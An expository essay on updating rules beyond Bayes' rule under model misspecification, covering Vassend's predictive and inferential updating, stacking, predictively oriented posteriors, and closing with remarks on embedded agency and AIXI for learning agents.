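Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used accuracy to defend Bayes' rule itself. They asked which plan for responding to evidence an inquirer should expect to leave her with the most accurate probabilities. Take the earlier coin whose chance of heads is either 10% or 20%, with equal probability, while the hypothesis set contains only 1% and 25%. The best hypothesis is the one numerically closest to the true chance. Before the toss, the probabilities are:

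| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% is best | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 25% is best | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If she plans to give "25% is best" a probability of x after heads, the expected squared error from that part of the plan is

0.10 × (1 − x)² + 0.05 × x²

This is smallest when x is 2/3, where it equals 0.033. Dividing 0.10 by the total for heads also gives 2/3, so she should expect ordinary conditioning on the table to be the most accurate plan.

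The calculation needs every number in the heads column. Statisticians call such a table a joint distribution because it gives a probability to each combination of hypothesis and data. A prior and a likelihood always produce one, but a prior and an arbitrary evidential measure may not, because the measure's scores need not be probabilities. For example, the builder can score a line by its largest error on the recorded storms, but that score is not the probability of those storms if that line is the best one.

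Betting arguments for Bayes' rule have the same limitation. Suppose the inquirer accepts the table but plans to set her probability that 25% is best to 0.96 after heads, the value she would get by multiplying her prior by the likelihoods of 1% and 25%. Before the toss, a bookmaker buys from her, for 67 cents, a bet that pays $1 if 25% is best and is called off if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the bookmaker sells the bet back to her for 96 cents. With a small side bet on heads, the bookmaker profits however the coin lands. But the 67-cent price comes from the joint distribution, so if she has none, the bookmaker has no earlier price to exploit.

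In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg (2015) treats a known joint distribution as the condition for using Bayes' theorem, and notes that even the theorem's critics in classical statistics accepted it when that condition held.

Vassend concludes that a different kind of argument is needed. The coin example suggests the stronger conclusion that any new rule should apply only when the inquirer has no joint distribution. When she has one, the accuracy argument supports 0.67, and a rule that gives 0.96 is worse by her own standards.

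### Combining and normalising

In his own argument, Vassend treats Bayes' rule as two steps, combining (by multiplying) and normalising (by rescaling), and asks what other functions could perform each step.

Let c(x, y) be the function that combines two numbers, which may be a prior and a score or two scores. The September 2019 draft of the paper imposes four conditions:

- The order of the two numbers makes no difference.
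- With three numbers, it makes no difference which two the inquirer combines first.
- The function is smooth enough to differentiate twice.
- The effect of one score does not depend on the effect of the other, which Vassend expresses as ∂²c/∂x∂y = k, for some constant k.

From these Vassend derives that c must be x + y if k is 0, and x × y otherwise.

The normalising step may send the lowest totals to 0, but must keep the others in the same order. Normalising after each piece of evidence should also give the same result as normalising only at the end. The inquirer must then normalise by multiplying every total by the same constant if she combined by multiplying, or by adding the same constant to every total if she combined by adding.

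This leaves two rules. Inferential updating is the multiplying rule:

new probability of H ∝ prior probability of H × evidential score of H

Ordinary Bayes is the case where the score is the likelihood, and the loss-based posterior is another special case. Predictive updating is the adding rule:

new probability of H = prior probability of H + evidential score of H + d, or 0 if that is negative

where d is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

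In this example, three hypotheses have equal priors and scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9. Adding the scores to the priors gives 0.233, 0.133 and −0.567. Adding 0.4 to each would bring the sum to 1 but leave the third negative, so we set the third to 0 and add 0.317 to each of the other two instead. Inferential updating requires positive scores, so the last column uses the exponentials of the scores, 0.905, 0.819 and 0.407.

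| Hypothesis | Score | Predictive updating | Inferential updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| C | −0.9 | 0 | 0.19 |

Vassend argues that the choice of rule depends on the inquirer's aim. If she wants to find the hypothesis closest to the truth, she should never exclude one completely unless the evidence logically refutes it, because the data so far may be misleading. Vassend calls this requirement Regularity, and only inferential updating meets it. If she wants to average the hypotheses' forecasts, she has reason to drop a hypothesis that has forecast very badly, because it can make the average less accurate. But she should drop as few as possible, because relying on the single hypothesis with the best record risks overfitting.

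For forecasts of a quantity, Vassend suggests scoring hypotheses by the continuous ranked probability score. This is the average distance between the outcome and values drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such values. The score is in the units of the measurements, and lower is better, so the inquirer should reverse its sign before adding it. In the example of the jammed wind gauge, the correct hypothesis scores 94.4 knots on the reading of 0 knots, and its rival scores 93.1. On an ordinary reading they score 5.6 and 9.6 on average, so such a reading counts for the correct hypothesis about three times as much as the jammed reading counts against it.

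However, predictive updating adds a score in knots to a probability, so someone who measured in metres per second would get different answers. Vassend therefore multiplies the score by a constant that the inquirer must choose. If the three scores above were a tenth as large, predictive updating would give probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.28, and would not drop any hypothesis. The constant has the same role as the learning rate, and the argument does not determine its value either.

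Vassend leaves open whether predictive updating forecasts better than Bayes' rule in practice. Vassend's later paper, *On the Ecological and Internal Rationality of Bayesian Conditionalization* (2021), argues that other updating strategies beat Bayes' rule in some common and very simple situations, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

### A function that is neither a sum nor a product

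The derivation has two gaps. Neither of the objections that follow comes from the literature, but both are easy to check by hand.

Consider the function

c(x, y) = x + y + xy

Swapping x and y in c(x, y) = x + y + xy does not change the result. Combining three numbers gives x + y + z + xy + xz + yz + xyz, whichever two are combined first. The function is smooth, and its mixed derivative ∂²c/∂x∂y is 1 everywhere. It therefore meets all four conditions, but it is neither x + y nor x × y.

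The proof in the September draft goes wrong when it combines three scores. It assumes the result contains a term for the product of all three scores but no terms for products of pairs, such as xy, which is false for the function above. The published version came out that October and may state the conditions differently.

The new function is multiplication on a shifted scale, because 1 + c(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y). Prior probabilities already have a scale, so the shift changes the answers. To normalise with this function, the inquirer multiplies each value of 1 + c by the same constant, and sets a hypothesis's probability to 0 if it would otherwise be negative. For the three hypotheses in the table, this gives 0.59, 0.41 and 0, so it is a third rule that differs from both of Vassend's.

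The third rule threatens the case for predictive updating, which was supposed to be the only acceptable rule that drops hypotheses while dropping as few as possible. The case for inferential updating is unaffected, because the third rule violates Regularity.

One repair is to require that a hypothesis with a prior of 0 stay at 0 whatever the evidence. Together with the other conditions, this leaves only the product, apart from the units of the scores. But it excludes the sum as well, since adding a score can raise a hypothesis above 0. Requiring the mixed derivative to be exactly 0 would instead keep the sum and exclude the new function. This fits Vassend's explanation of the condition better, since the effect of one score would then not depend on the other. But it would exclude Bayes' rule, because in a product the effect of raising one score is proportional to the other. Vassend could still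 require the inquirer to use either the sum or the product, but that would assume what the theorem was meant to prove.

### Evidence in a different order

The other gap concerns predictive updating. Suppose two hypotheses each start with a probability of 0.5, and one observation gives them scores of 0 and −2, while another gives them −2 and 0.

| Order | After one observation | After both |
|---|---|---|
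| (0, −2), then (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (−2, 0), then (0, −2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Both at once | | (0.5, 0.5) |

The hypotheses did equally well overall, but the inquirer ends up certain of whichever did better on the last observation. Even if the first hypothesis scores 0 and the second −2 on a hundred observations in a row, so that the probabilities stay at 1 and 0, a single observation with the scores reversed makes her certain of the second.

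This happens because setting a hypothesis to 0 discards the information about how far below 0 it would have fallen. Vassend requires that the order of the evidence make no difference, but the main argument applies this requirement only to adding a constant, not to replacing negative numbers with 0. An appendix gives an alternative argument that applies the requirement to the whole normalising step, and predictive updating fails that requirement.

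The inquirer can repair the rule by keeping a running total of prior plus scores for each hypothesis, and replacing negative numbers with 0 only when she reports her probabilities. In the example, both totals are then −1.5 in either order, and the probabilities are equal. But this is no longer a rule for updating probabilities, because two inquirers who both report probabilities of 1 and 0 may respond differently to the next observation if one has a larger lead in her totals.

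Forgetting old failures can help if the process being forecast keeps changing, so some forecasters might prefer the original rule. That would be a reason to favour recent evidence at a rate the forecaster chooses, but under the original rule the forgetting depends on whether a hypothesis happened to reach 0.

### The largest error on the data

Inferential updating works with evidential measures that do not add up over observations, such as the builder's. Suppose she scores a line by exp(−w × largest error), and the line misses one storm by 3 knots and the next by 5. The first storm contributes a factor of exp(−3w). The second raises the largest error by 2, so it contributes exp(−2w). If the storms came in the other order, the factors would be exp(−5w) and 1. The product is exp(−5w) in either order.

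Under Vassend's Coherence Requirement, the score for two pieces of evidence must equal the score for the first times the score for the second given the first. This requirement is weak, because any measure that gives every data set a positive score can meet it. The inquirer can simply define the second factor as the score for both pieces divided by the score for the first. For example, dividing by 1 plus the total loss meets the requirement, although it failed Bissiri and colleagues' test of coherence. A loss of 1 on the first observation multiplies the score by 1/2, and another loss of 1 multiplies it by 2/3. The argument for inferential updating therefore specifies how to use an evidential measure but hardly restricts which measures are acceptable.

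Most of the justification comes from also requiring the measure to favour the hypotheses closest to the truth as evidence accumulates. Vassend suggests the largest error on the data as a reasonable measure for someone in the builder's position. But when measurements are noisy, this measure comes to favour the closest hypotheses extremely slowly.

In the storm example, the true curve is x², and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The line x − 1/8 has the smallest maximum error from the curve, while the likelihood favours x − 1/6. The table shows roughly how often x − 1/8 also has the smaller maximum error of the two lines on the recorded storms.

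| Storms recorded | Chance that x − 1/8 is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 55% |

For any realistic number of storms, the builder would do slightly better by tossing a coin, because both lines lie above the curve over a wide middle range and below it only near the ends. More storms therefore occur where an unusually low measurement can produce the largest error, which favours the lower line, x − 1/6.

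If the noise were a tenth as large, the measure would pick the right line from 100 storms almost every time. With the original noise, she would do much better with the earlier method of fitting a parabola first. That method picks x − 1/8 from 100 storms more than 98% of the time, although it helps that the true curve here is a parabola. The general difficulty is that the largest error measured from the data can differ from the largest error measured from the curve, and an evidential measure can only use the data.

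### Parsimony in evolutionary trees

Vassend's most developed example is parsimony, the older method of choosing the evolutionary tree that needs the fewest homoplasies to explain the data. A homoplasy is an innovation that arose independently in more than one lineage, such as a sound that two languages share but their latest common ancestor lacked.

To use parsimony in inferential updating, we need to turn a count of homoplasies into a score. Suppose explaining some data takes x homoplasies, and explaining further data takes y more. The Coherence Requirement then says that the score for x + y must be the score for x times the score for y. If more homoplasies always mean a lower score, the only solution is

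score of tree T = a^(−number of homoplasies T needs)

for some number a greater than 1.

Say a linguist compares four languages, A, B, C and D, using ten innovations that each occur in exactly two of them. Six innovations pair A with B or C with D, three pair A with C or B with D, and one pairs A with D. Of the three trees that divide the languages into two pairs, the one that groups A with B needs 4 homoplasies, the one that groups A with C needs 7, and the one that groups A with D needs 9. Each homoplasy divides a tree's likelihood by a. With equal priors and a = 2, the trees' probabilities are 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. With a = 1.1, they are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The ranking is the same for both values of a, but the degrees of confidence are very different, so a is another learning rate that the linguist has to choose.

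In a more speculative example, Vassend counts the ad hoc assumptions that a scientific theory needs. The counts for separate sets of data can't always be added together. If a theory needs three assumptions to explain one set and two to explain another, but one assumption serves for both, the total is four, so the second set requires only one further assumption. Vassend also suggests a prior of a^(−number of basic entities the theory posits), and notes that this fixes a, because the priors must sum to 1. If three theories posit one, two and three entities, a is 1.84. But if we drop the third theory, a falls to 1.62, so every ad hoc assumption counts for less, and it is hard to see why removing a rival should have that effect.

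The example of trees shows why researchers might use a measure other than the likelihood, but not that they should. Parsimony can mislead even when the true history is a tree. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein proved in 1978 that if two lineages change much faster than the others, they may acquire so many of the same traits by chance that parsimony groups them together, and more data make the mistake more certain. Vassend recognises that the method is sensible only if trees with fewer homoplasies are generally closer to the real history. That depends on how fast the lineages changed and on what the linguist or biologist means by "close".

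### Extra credit for good explanations

The philosopher Igor Douven wants both explanatory quality and likelihood to count. According to a review of his book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges explanations by virtues such as simplicity, scope and coherence with background knowledge, and argues that relying on them is often rational. The standing of this kind of inference, known as abduction or inference to the best explanation, is still controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

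Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers considered a rule that multiplies prior by likelihood as usual, then adds a bonus for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and rescales. Vassend's conditions exclude it because it mixes multiplying and adding. Under this rule, the order of the evidence can affect the result even when it should not. In one example, two hypotheses with equal priors put a coin's chance of heads at 25% and 75%, and after each toss a bonus of 0.1 goes to the hypothesis that made the result more probable. The 25% hypothesis ends up with a probability of 0.56 after a head and then a tail, but 0.44 after a tail and then a head, although each sequence has the same probability under both hypotheses.

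The order doesn't matter if the bonus is multiplied rather than added. Vassend counts the rules in another Douven paper, from 2016, as a form of inferential updating.

Defenders of such rules argue that they can find the true hypothesis faster than Bayes' rule with an acceptable loss of accuracy. This argument is weaker when no hypothesis is true. For the fair coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, 10 more heads than tails gives ordinary Bayesian odds of 58 to 1 for 0.6. If the hypothesis that made each toss more probable also gets a 20% bonus, the odds are 357 to 1. Here the bonus acts like a learning rate above 1, whereas most remedies for misspecification in the previous section needed a rate below 1. A bonus for simplicity or scope might behave better, since it would not simply reward the likelihood a second time.

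### Grades of possibility

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif keep the multiplication but change the normalising step. Since the best hypothesis in a possibility function always has a grade of 1, they divide by the largest product instead of the sum. If the three hypotheses in the table each start with a grade of 1, which expresses complete ignorance, their grades after the evidence are 1, 0.90 and 0.45. Adding a fourth hypothesis with a score no higher than A's would leave these grades unchanged but would lower all three probabilities.

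One of their two derivations adapts the coherence argument for loss-based posteriors, replacing sums with maximums. The other starts from the idea that an updating rule should neither lose nor create information. They show that, under natural conditions, the information in a grade is minus its logarithm, so a grade of 1 carries no information and lower grades carry more. For each hypothesis, the combined information in the prior and the evidence should then equal the information in the result plus a term for how well the prior and evidence agree.

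Suppose A has a prior grade of 0.5 while B and C have 1. The evidence has grades of 1, 0.90 and 0.45, as before. The products are 0.5, 0.90 and 0.45, and dividing by the largest gives 0.55, 1 and 0.50. The prior supplies 0.69 of information about A, and the evidence supplies none. The result keeps 0.59, and the remaining 0.10 reflects the mild conflict between a prior that disfavours A and evidence that favours it. A rule that gave every hypothesis a higher grade than this rule does would lose information, and one that gave every hypothesis a lower grade would add information that was in neither the prior nor the evidence. Probabilities can't be compared this way because they must sum to 1, so they cannot all go up or all go down.

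The derivation assumes that independent pieces of information combine by multiplication, as Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge. Taking the smaller of two grades instead gives a different rule, which they leave for future work. This rule would interest the builder because, if each storm gives a line a grade of exp(−w × error), the smallest grade is exp(−w × largest error), which is her own measure. Taking the minimum gives the same result in any order or grouping, but the minimum function has a kink where the two grades are equal, so Vassend's smoothness condition excludes it.

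The new rule also shares a weakness with predictive updating. Suppose one storm gives lines A and B grades of 0.5 and 0.8, and the next gives them 0.9 and 0.6. Taking the smaller grade for each line leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.6, so B is ahead. But if the builder rescales after the first storm, the grades become 0.625 and 1. After the second storm they are 0.625 and 0.6, so A is ahead. To avoid this, she would again have to keep the original grades and rescale only when she reports the result.

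## Should the aim be the best hypothesis or the best prediction?

The updating rules so far score each hypothesis separately, and with enough data most of these rules favour a single hypothesis. Someone who only wants good forecasts may not need to choose one, because she can average the forecasts of several hypotheses. The posterior predictive distribution in ordinary Bayes is already such an average, and its forecasts have a guarantee that holds even if every hypothesis is false.

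### A guarantee for every sequence

This is the guarantee that held even while ordinary Bayes was overfitting Grünwald and van Ommen's regression. P(E), the divisor in Bayes' rule, is a sum that includes prior times likelihood for every hypothesis H in the set, so

P(E) ≥ P(H) × P(E | H)

−log P(E) ≤ −log P(E | H) − log P(H)

The left side of the second line is the inquirer's total log loss, and −log P(E | H) is the total log loss of H. Her loss therefore never exceeds that of H by more than −log P(H), even if an adversary chooses the data.

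A Bayesian who starts with even odds on two hypotheses never loses more than log 2 beyond the loss of the better one, and no forecaster can guarantee a smaller gap in general. Suppose one hypothesis is certain that a coin will land heads and the other is certain that it will land tails. Any forecaster must give at least one of the outcomes a probability of 1/2 or less. If that outcome occurs, her log loss is at least log 2, while the hypothesis that predicted it loses nothing.

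But the guarantee covers only the log loss. For example, an inquirer might start with even odds on two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6, and then see tosses that alternate, starting with heads. If she always guesses the outcome she finds more probable, and guesses tails when there is a tie, she is wrong every time, because each head leads her to expect heads just before a tail, and each tail restores the tie. Someone who stuck to either hypothesis would be wrong only half the time. Yet after every second toss, the inquirer's total log loss equals that of each hypothesis.

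The guarantee also takes the data as given, although an inquirer's decisions may affect what she observes. A lender who becomes convinced that new businesses never repay will stop lending to them and so collect no data that could correct her. The guarantee still holds for her forecasts on the loans she did make, but it doesn't compare her profits with what she would have earned by acting on another hypothesis from the start.

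Finally, the comparison is only with hypotheses in the set, and their averages are usually not in it.

### Two bad forecasts that make a good one

Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6, and gives them equal prior probability. If the coin is actually fair, her first forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. But as her posterior comes to strongly favor one hypothesis, her forecast moves close to 0.4 or 0.6. After 10,000 tosses, her total log loss is on average about 189 nats higher than if she had kept forecasting 0.5.

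Her weights are her probabilities that each hypothesis produced the whole series. A fixed half-and-half mixture describes a different process, in which someone makes a new choice between the two coins before every toss. No amount of evidence about which hypothesis produced the whole series will lead her to the mixture.

Bayes' rule minimises the average of the hypotheses' separate log losses plus the posterior's divergence from the prior. An average of losses can't be lower than the smallest of them, so as the data come to outweigh the prior, the weight moves to the hypothesis with the smallest loss. If we instead average the forecasts first and score the result, errors in opposite directions can cancel.

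The effect is larger in another example. Half of an inquirer's measurements come from a normal distribution centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each of her hypotheses is a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the hypotheses differ only in their means.

| Forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| Normal centred at 0 | 3.42 |
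| Normal centred at −2, or at 2 | 5.42 |
| Half-and-half average of the normals at −2 and 2 | 2.05 |

The separate losses for the normals at −2 and 2 average 5.42, which is much worse than the loss for the normal at 0. But the average of their forecasts is the true distribution. Ordinary Bayes concentrates on the normal at 0, the best single hypothesis, even though it describes the data poorly. It implies that 68% of measurements fall within 1 of zero, while only 16% do.

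Any rule that scores hypotheses one at a time has this difficulty. Vassend's predictive updating keeps several hypotheses in order to average them, but it scores each one separately, so the scores don't reflect that −2 and 2 complement each other.

An orthodox Bayesian can answer that the mixture should have been in the hypothesis set. If the inquirer with the coin gives a prior of only 0.01 to the hypothesis that each toss has a 50% chance of coming from either coin, the guarantee covers it too, so her total loss never exceeds the mixture's by more than 4.6. Yao and colleagues agree that a larger model containing the separate ones is ideal, but add that building it can take a lot of thought and computing. In one of their simulations, fitting a mixture took about thirty times as long as weighting separately fitted models, and the mixture's forecasts were worse when there were at most 50 observations.

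### Stacking

Stacking is a way to weight separately fitted models by how well their average predicts. David Wolpert and Leo Breiman developed it in the 1990s for predictions that consist of a single number, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. The procedure is:

1. Fit each model to all the data except one observation, and record the probability it gives to that observation.
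2. Do the same for every other observation in turn.
3. Find the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, for which the averaged forecasts of the left-out observations have the best log score.
4. Fit each model to all the data, and forecast with those weights.

In symbols, the third step maximises

(1/n) × sum over observations i of log [sum over models k of wₖ × p(yᵢ | the other observations, model k)]

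If the models were fitted to the observations they were predicting, a very flexible one could get more weight by fitting noise. Refitting every model without each observation in turn would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once. They then estimate what it would have predicted without a given observation by giving less weight to parameter values that made that observation probable.

In their simplest experiment, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. For sample sizes from 3 to 200, the researchers tested each set of weights on 200 new observations and averaged the scores over 500 simulations. Ordinary Bayesian averaging converged on the candidate with a mean of 3, while stacking kept a combination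 of candidates and had the better log score at all but the smallest sample sizes.

The candidate at 3 has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth, while the best combination, with roughly 60% of the weight on 3 and 40% on 4, has a divergence of about 0.011. The combination's divergence can't reach zero because averaging two normals with different means gives a distribution wider than either. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) takes up this limitation, which applies whenever the true process isn't itself an average of the candidates.

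In the same experiment, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the candidate at 4, and the Bayesian forecasts got worse. Suppose 15 observations average 3.4. The odds then favour 3 over 4 by about 4.5 to 1, but with ten copies of 4, each given the same prior as 3, the copies together outweigh 3 by more than 2 to 1. A careful Bayesian would divide one prior among the copies, but it is harder to decide how much each model should get when the models are merely similar. Stacking was unaffected because copies don't change which averages it can form.

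Bayesian averaging is also sensitive to the priors on each model's parameters. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the model's odds relative to its rivals by about ten. Stacking avoids this because it uses only the fitted models' forecasts.

Stacking also has weaknesses. Yao and colleagues found their approximate scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Spreading weight across more models doesn't always improve the forecasts, either. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), where a language model generates the candidate models from a prompt, stacking used more of the candidates than Bayesian averaging did but only matched its performance on held-out data.

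Stacking straight lines with fixed weights would not give the builder a curve either, because the centre of the averaged forecast is another straight line, although the forecast may be wider. She would need weights that change with air pressure, so that a shallow line counts for more in weak storms and a steep one in fierce storms. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) uses weights of this kind to combine three models of stars, giving each model more weight for the stars it predicts well.

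### Predictively oriented posteriors

Stacking sets the weights between models but still uses ordinary Bayesian inference for the parameters inside each one. If an inquirer has only one model, such as "a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean", that model gets all the weight, and her forecast for the measurements around −2 and 2 will still be centred near 0.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, weight the parameter values themselves by how well their average predicts. With the log loss and a learning rate of 1, the two methods choose the weights q that minimise:

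ordinary Bayes: (average under q of the separate log losses) + KL(q, prior)

predictively oriented: (log loss of the forecast averaged under q) + KL(q, prior)

The general version allows any proper scoring rule and any learning rate. The prior keeps the weights from fitting noise, as leaving out observations does in stacking.

For the coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 and even prior odds, the two methods give:

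| Heads | Bayes: weight on 0.6 | Bayes: forecast of heads | Predictively oriented: weight on 0.6 | Predictively oriented: forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.597 | 0.70 | 0.540 |
| 5,050 of 10,000 | practically 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.505 |

The longer record makes the ordinary Bayesian more certain of 0.6, but it moves the predictively oriented forecast closer to 0.5. In the example with two groups of measurements, about half of the predictively oriented weight ends up around −2 and about half around 2.

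McLatchie and colleagues prove that, for independent data and under regularity conditions, these forecasts approach the best that any average of the hypotheses can achieve. The gap shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n. If some average beats every single hypothesis, the method eventually forecasts strictly better than a loss-based posterior that uses the same scoring rule. If some average equals the true distribution, the forecasts converge to it. If one of the hypotheses is true, the method's disadvantage against the loss-based posterior shrinks to zero.

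The proofs use a learning rate that gives the data less influence than ordinary Bayes does. As a result, when one hypothesis is true, the bound on the error in its parameter shrinks with the fourth root of the number of observations instead of the square root. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much for ordinary Bayes.

In their largest experiment, McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness and colour. Redshift measures how far an object's light has stretched towards longer wavelengths. Most of the objects had low redshifts, but a few had very high ones, and a regression with 21 parameters and normal errors could not reproduce that long tail. At coverage levels above 90%, ordinary Bayesian intervals were systematically too narrow. The predictively oriented intervals came much closer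 to their stated coverage, and the predictively oriented method also had lower log loss on held-out objects.

White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, applied prediction-oriented inference to physics models, including one of a contaminant spreading through porous ground. They report that it can describe the uncertainty better. They also used it to estimate corrections built into the physical equations. This use may matter more, because a correction can change the shape of a forecast, while averaging mostly widens it.

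### Computing the weights

For a few hypotheses, finding the best weights is easy. For a continuous parameter, the solution has no explicit formula, and standard sampling methods need one. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, therefore replace the full distribution of weights with m copies of the parameter, each of which can take a different value. They score the equally weighted average of the m forecasts. The probability of any combination of values does have an explicit formula:

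product of the m priors × exp(−m × learning rate × average loss of the averaged forecast)

With two copies and data clustered around −2 and 2, the most probable combinations have one copy near each value. As the number of copies, m, increases, the remaining error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

They also found a faster method for the log loss, which works when m times the learning rate, divided by the number of observations, is a whole number. It divides each observation at random among the copies, giving larger shares to copies that made the observation more probable. Each copy then updates by Bayes' rule on its own share, and the two steps repeat.

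They tested the method on crime counts from 85 regions of France, which André-Michel Guerry published in 1833. The hypotheses related crime to literacy, wealth, lottery participation and other social conditions. With 16 copies, the predictively oriented posterior already forecast left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes did. With 256 copies, the faster method cut the time for 4,000 draws from about four hours to two minutes.

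### What the weights do not tell

Under Bayes' rule, the inquirer needs only her current probabilities and the next observation to work out her new probabilities. Predictively oriented weights don't allow this, even with faster computing. A weight of 0.70 on the 0.6 coin might come from 55 heads in 100 tosses or from about 5,396 heads in 10,000. One more head raises the weight to 0.72 in the first case and by about 0.0002 in the second. To update, she has to keep her data, or at least a summary such as the counts, and solve the problem again. The method therefore fails the coherence requirement that Bissiri and colleagues used to justify loss-based posteriors.

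The weights aren't degrees of belief in the hypotheses either. Suppose the inquirer has 900 measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, but all her hypotheses are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A weighted average of these hypotheses matches the real distribution exactly if their means are normally distributed around the true mean with a standard deviation of 2.83. With enough data, the predictively oriented weights approach this spread, which puts 95% of the weight on means within 5.5 of the true one. But she can already estimate the mean to within about 0.2, so if she read the weights as beliefs about the mean, she would be far too uncertain.

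Averaging can even hide which hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin is fair and the hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, with equal priors. Keeping a third of the weight on each gives a forecast of 0.5. If exactly half the tosses are heads, the method would leave those weights unchanged however many tosses there are, while ordinary Bayes would become nearly certain of 0.5. The forecasts are correct, but the weights don't show whether the coin is fair. The proof by McLatchie and colleagues that the weights converge assumes that similar forecasts can come only from similar weights, which is false for single coin tosses.

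The same caution applies to stacking weights. Yao and colleagues combined eight models that predict which households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells switched to a safer well. A model with flexible curves got most of the weight. The simplest model is a special case of the flexible one, but it still got 0.09, apparently because it smoothed out a fluctuation in the flexible curve at very short distances. That weight reflects what the simple model adds to the forecast, not how probable the model is.

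If the predictively oriented weights stay spread out as data accumulate, the inquirer may infer that no single hypothesis fits all the data. An ordinary posterior would not reveal this. McLatchie and colleagues (2026) compared the two using an experiment on neutrons scattering off calcium. For a parameter that describes how sharp the edge of the nucleus is, the predictively oriented weights closely matched the range that physicists accept, while the ordinary posterior put much of its probability below that range.

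Explaining why the weights are spread out is harder. When McLatchie and colleagues fitted a standard curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the weights for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. But the analysis used only the distance and result of each putt. A single group whose curve had a different shape from the standard one could produce the same overall success rate at every distance as two groups with different curves. Records of which golfer took each putt could distinguish the two explanations.

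Jewson warns against gaining flexibility by giving up the structure and interpretability of a simpler model. A simulated epidemic in the 2026 paper shows why this matters. Its infection rate fell from 0.25 to 0.2 after a public health intervention, but the hypotheses assumed a constant rate. Ordinary Bayes concentrated on one compromise rate, while the predictively oriented forecast was wider and less overconfident. If the next epidemic follows the same course, the wider forecast is better. But a hospital planning for next week needs to know that the rate is now 0.2. Weights on constant rates don't show when each rate applied, so the hospital needs a hypothesis in which the rate can change.

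## What follows for artificial agents that learn from data?

A statistician at the hospital can add the missing hypothesis when she sees the forecasts go wrong. An artificial agent that learns on its own may have only the hypotheses its designers gave it, and it uses them to choose actions as well as to forecast. Much of the theory of such agents assumes realizability, meaning the true environment is one of those hypotheses.

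### A world larger than the agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. One plays a video game from outside it, so he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. The other is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. Such a model would also have to include her, and a complete model of her would be as big as she is.

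Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more complex than itself. A commenter replies with a counterexample in which a learner has to tell which of two functions it is facing. For any network of points, the first gives the size of the largest group in which all the points are joined, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if the learner can choose the network, it can ask about one in which every point is joined to every other. The first function then gives the number of points and the second gives 1, so a single answer identifies the function.

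The answer in that discussion is that such cases are contrived. A hypothesis set that is practical to write down and feasible to learn seems extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. Even the right hypothesis might be of little use. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but can work out the consequences only roughly. Such an agent can't calculate the likelihoods required by Bayes' rule.

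Without realizability, a Bayesian agent keeps the guarantee on its total log loss, but little else is certain. Demski and Garrabrant warn that its posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may be wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causes.

Gelb gives a simple example of forecasts that never settle. A sequence consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The agent assumes that a coin with some fixed chance of heads produced the sequence, so its hypothesis set doesn't include this pattern, even though the pattern is easy to describe. It starts with a flat prior over the chance of heads. After the first ten runs it has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, so it gives the next head a probability of 0.33. The next 1,024 results are all heads, and for the first third of them the agent still considers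 tails more probable. By the end of the run its forecast has risen to 0.67, but the next 2,048 results are all tails.

### Every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff induction is meant to avoid such gaps by including everything a computer program could produce. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start out more probable. The total log loss of an agent using this prior therefore exceeds that of any 1,000-bit program by at most 1,000 × log 2, or about 693. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under this prior.

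Demski and Garrabrant point out that the bound on AIXI's forecasts doesn't require the world to be computable. The existing results about AIXI's actions, however, all assume realizability. If the environment was drawn from AIXI's prior, AIXI gets the highest expected reward almost by definition. A variant that acts partly at random eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random bits could simulate.

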